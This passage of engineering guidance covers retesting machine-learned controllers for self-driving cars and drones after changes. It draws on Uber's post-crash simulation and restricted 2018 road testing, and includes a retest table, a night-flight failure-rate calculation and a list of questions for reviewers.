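Uber's simulation after the crash had a similar limit. It replayed the circumstances of the crash with new software, which detected the woman at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The result shows that the changes worked for that encounter. Simulations that varied the speed, angle and clothing would have given better evidence of whether the changes worked for other pedestrians.

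### What to retest after a change

| Change | Reassess first | Then retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | Whether the network now gives larger commands or makes different kinds of error | Everything that depends on the network's output, including proofs |
| New training data | The labels, and whether any test cases have entered the training data | The same, with new cases in place of those used for training |
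| New or moved sensor | Preprocessing, the input filter, and failures that sensors share | The whole chain from sensor to command |
| Wider operating conditions | The severity of each failure condition in the new conditions | The new conditions and the boundary with the old ones |
| More authority | Severity, and assumptions about people and backups | Monitors, handovers and human reactions, starting from real causes |
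| A safeguard removed or disabled | Every hazard that relied on it | The remaining safeguards, without the one removed |

Retraining needs the most work because it can change any output. It can also increase a controller's effective authority without anyone deciding to increase it. For example, a network whose software limit has always been 30 degrees of tilt might use at most 10 degrees during its tests and 25 after retraining. The backup may then have to recover from positions that nobody has tested. Engineers should compare the range of commands before and after each update.

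If the network stays the same, engineers can keep the old results for the old conditions. Suppose tests have shown that a drone fails in at most 0.05% of daytime descents. Its operator now wants to make 10% of descents at night, with an overall limit of 0.1%. Night descents may then fail at most

(0.1% − 0.9 × 0.05%) / 0.1 = 0.55%

of the time. If the daytime limit and the night limit each hold with 97.5% confidence, the overall limit holds with at least 95%. The operator needs 669 night descents without a failure, as long as a failure rate of 0.55% is also acceptable for the night descents alone. If the makers retrain the network for night flights, they have to repeat the daytime tests as well.

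A good result within narrow limits doesn't carry over to wider ones. When Uber resumed road testing in December 2018, it limited itself to a one-mile loop and 25 miles per hour, with two operators in each car and Volvo's braking system switched on. Uber no longer suppressed emergency braking, and it told the NTSB that this had not led to more false alarms. That is evidence only for speeds up to 25 miles per hour. Uber would have needed to measure false alarms again before returning to 45 miles per hour, its test speed before the crash, because hard braking at that speed is more dangerous for the cars behind.

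### Questions for a reviewer

1. Which severity classes would rise if people reacted late, or if a safeguard didn't work?
2. What evidence supports each of those assumptions, and does it come from ordinary users or from experts?
3. Do any tests start from the real cause of a hazard, so that its side effects appear too?
4. Which ordinary human behaviour, including illegal behaviour, have the designers excluded?
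5. What do operators, trainers and maintenance staff know that is missing from the worksheet?
6. Who looked for hazards outside the list, and what did they find?
7. What has changed since the last assessment, and who checked the effect on severity?
8. Which recent failure, near miss or monitor activation led to a change in the assessment? If none did, why not?
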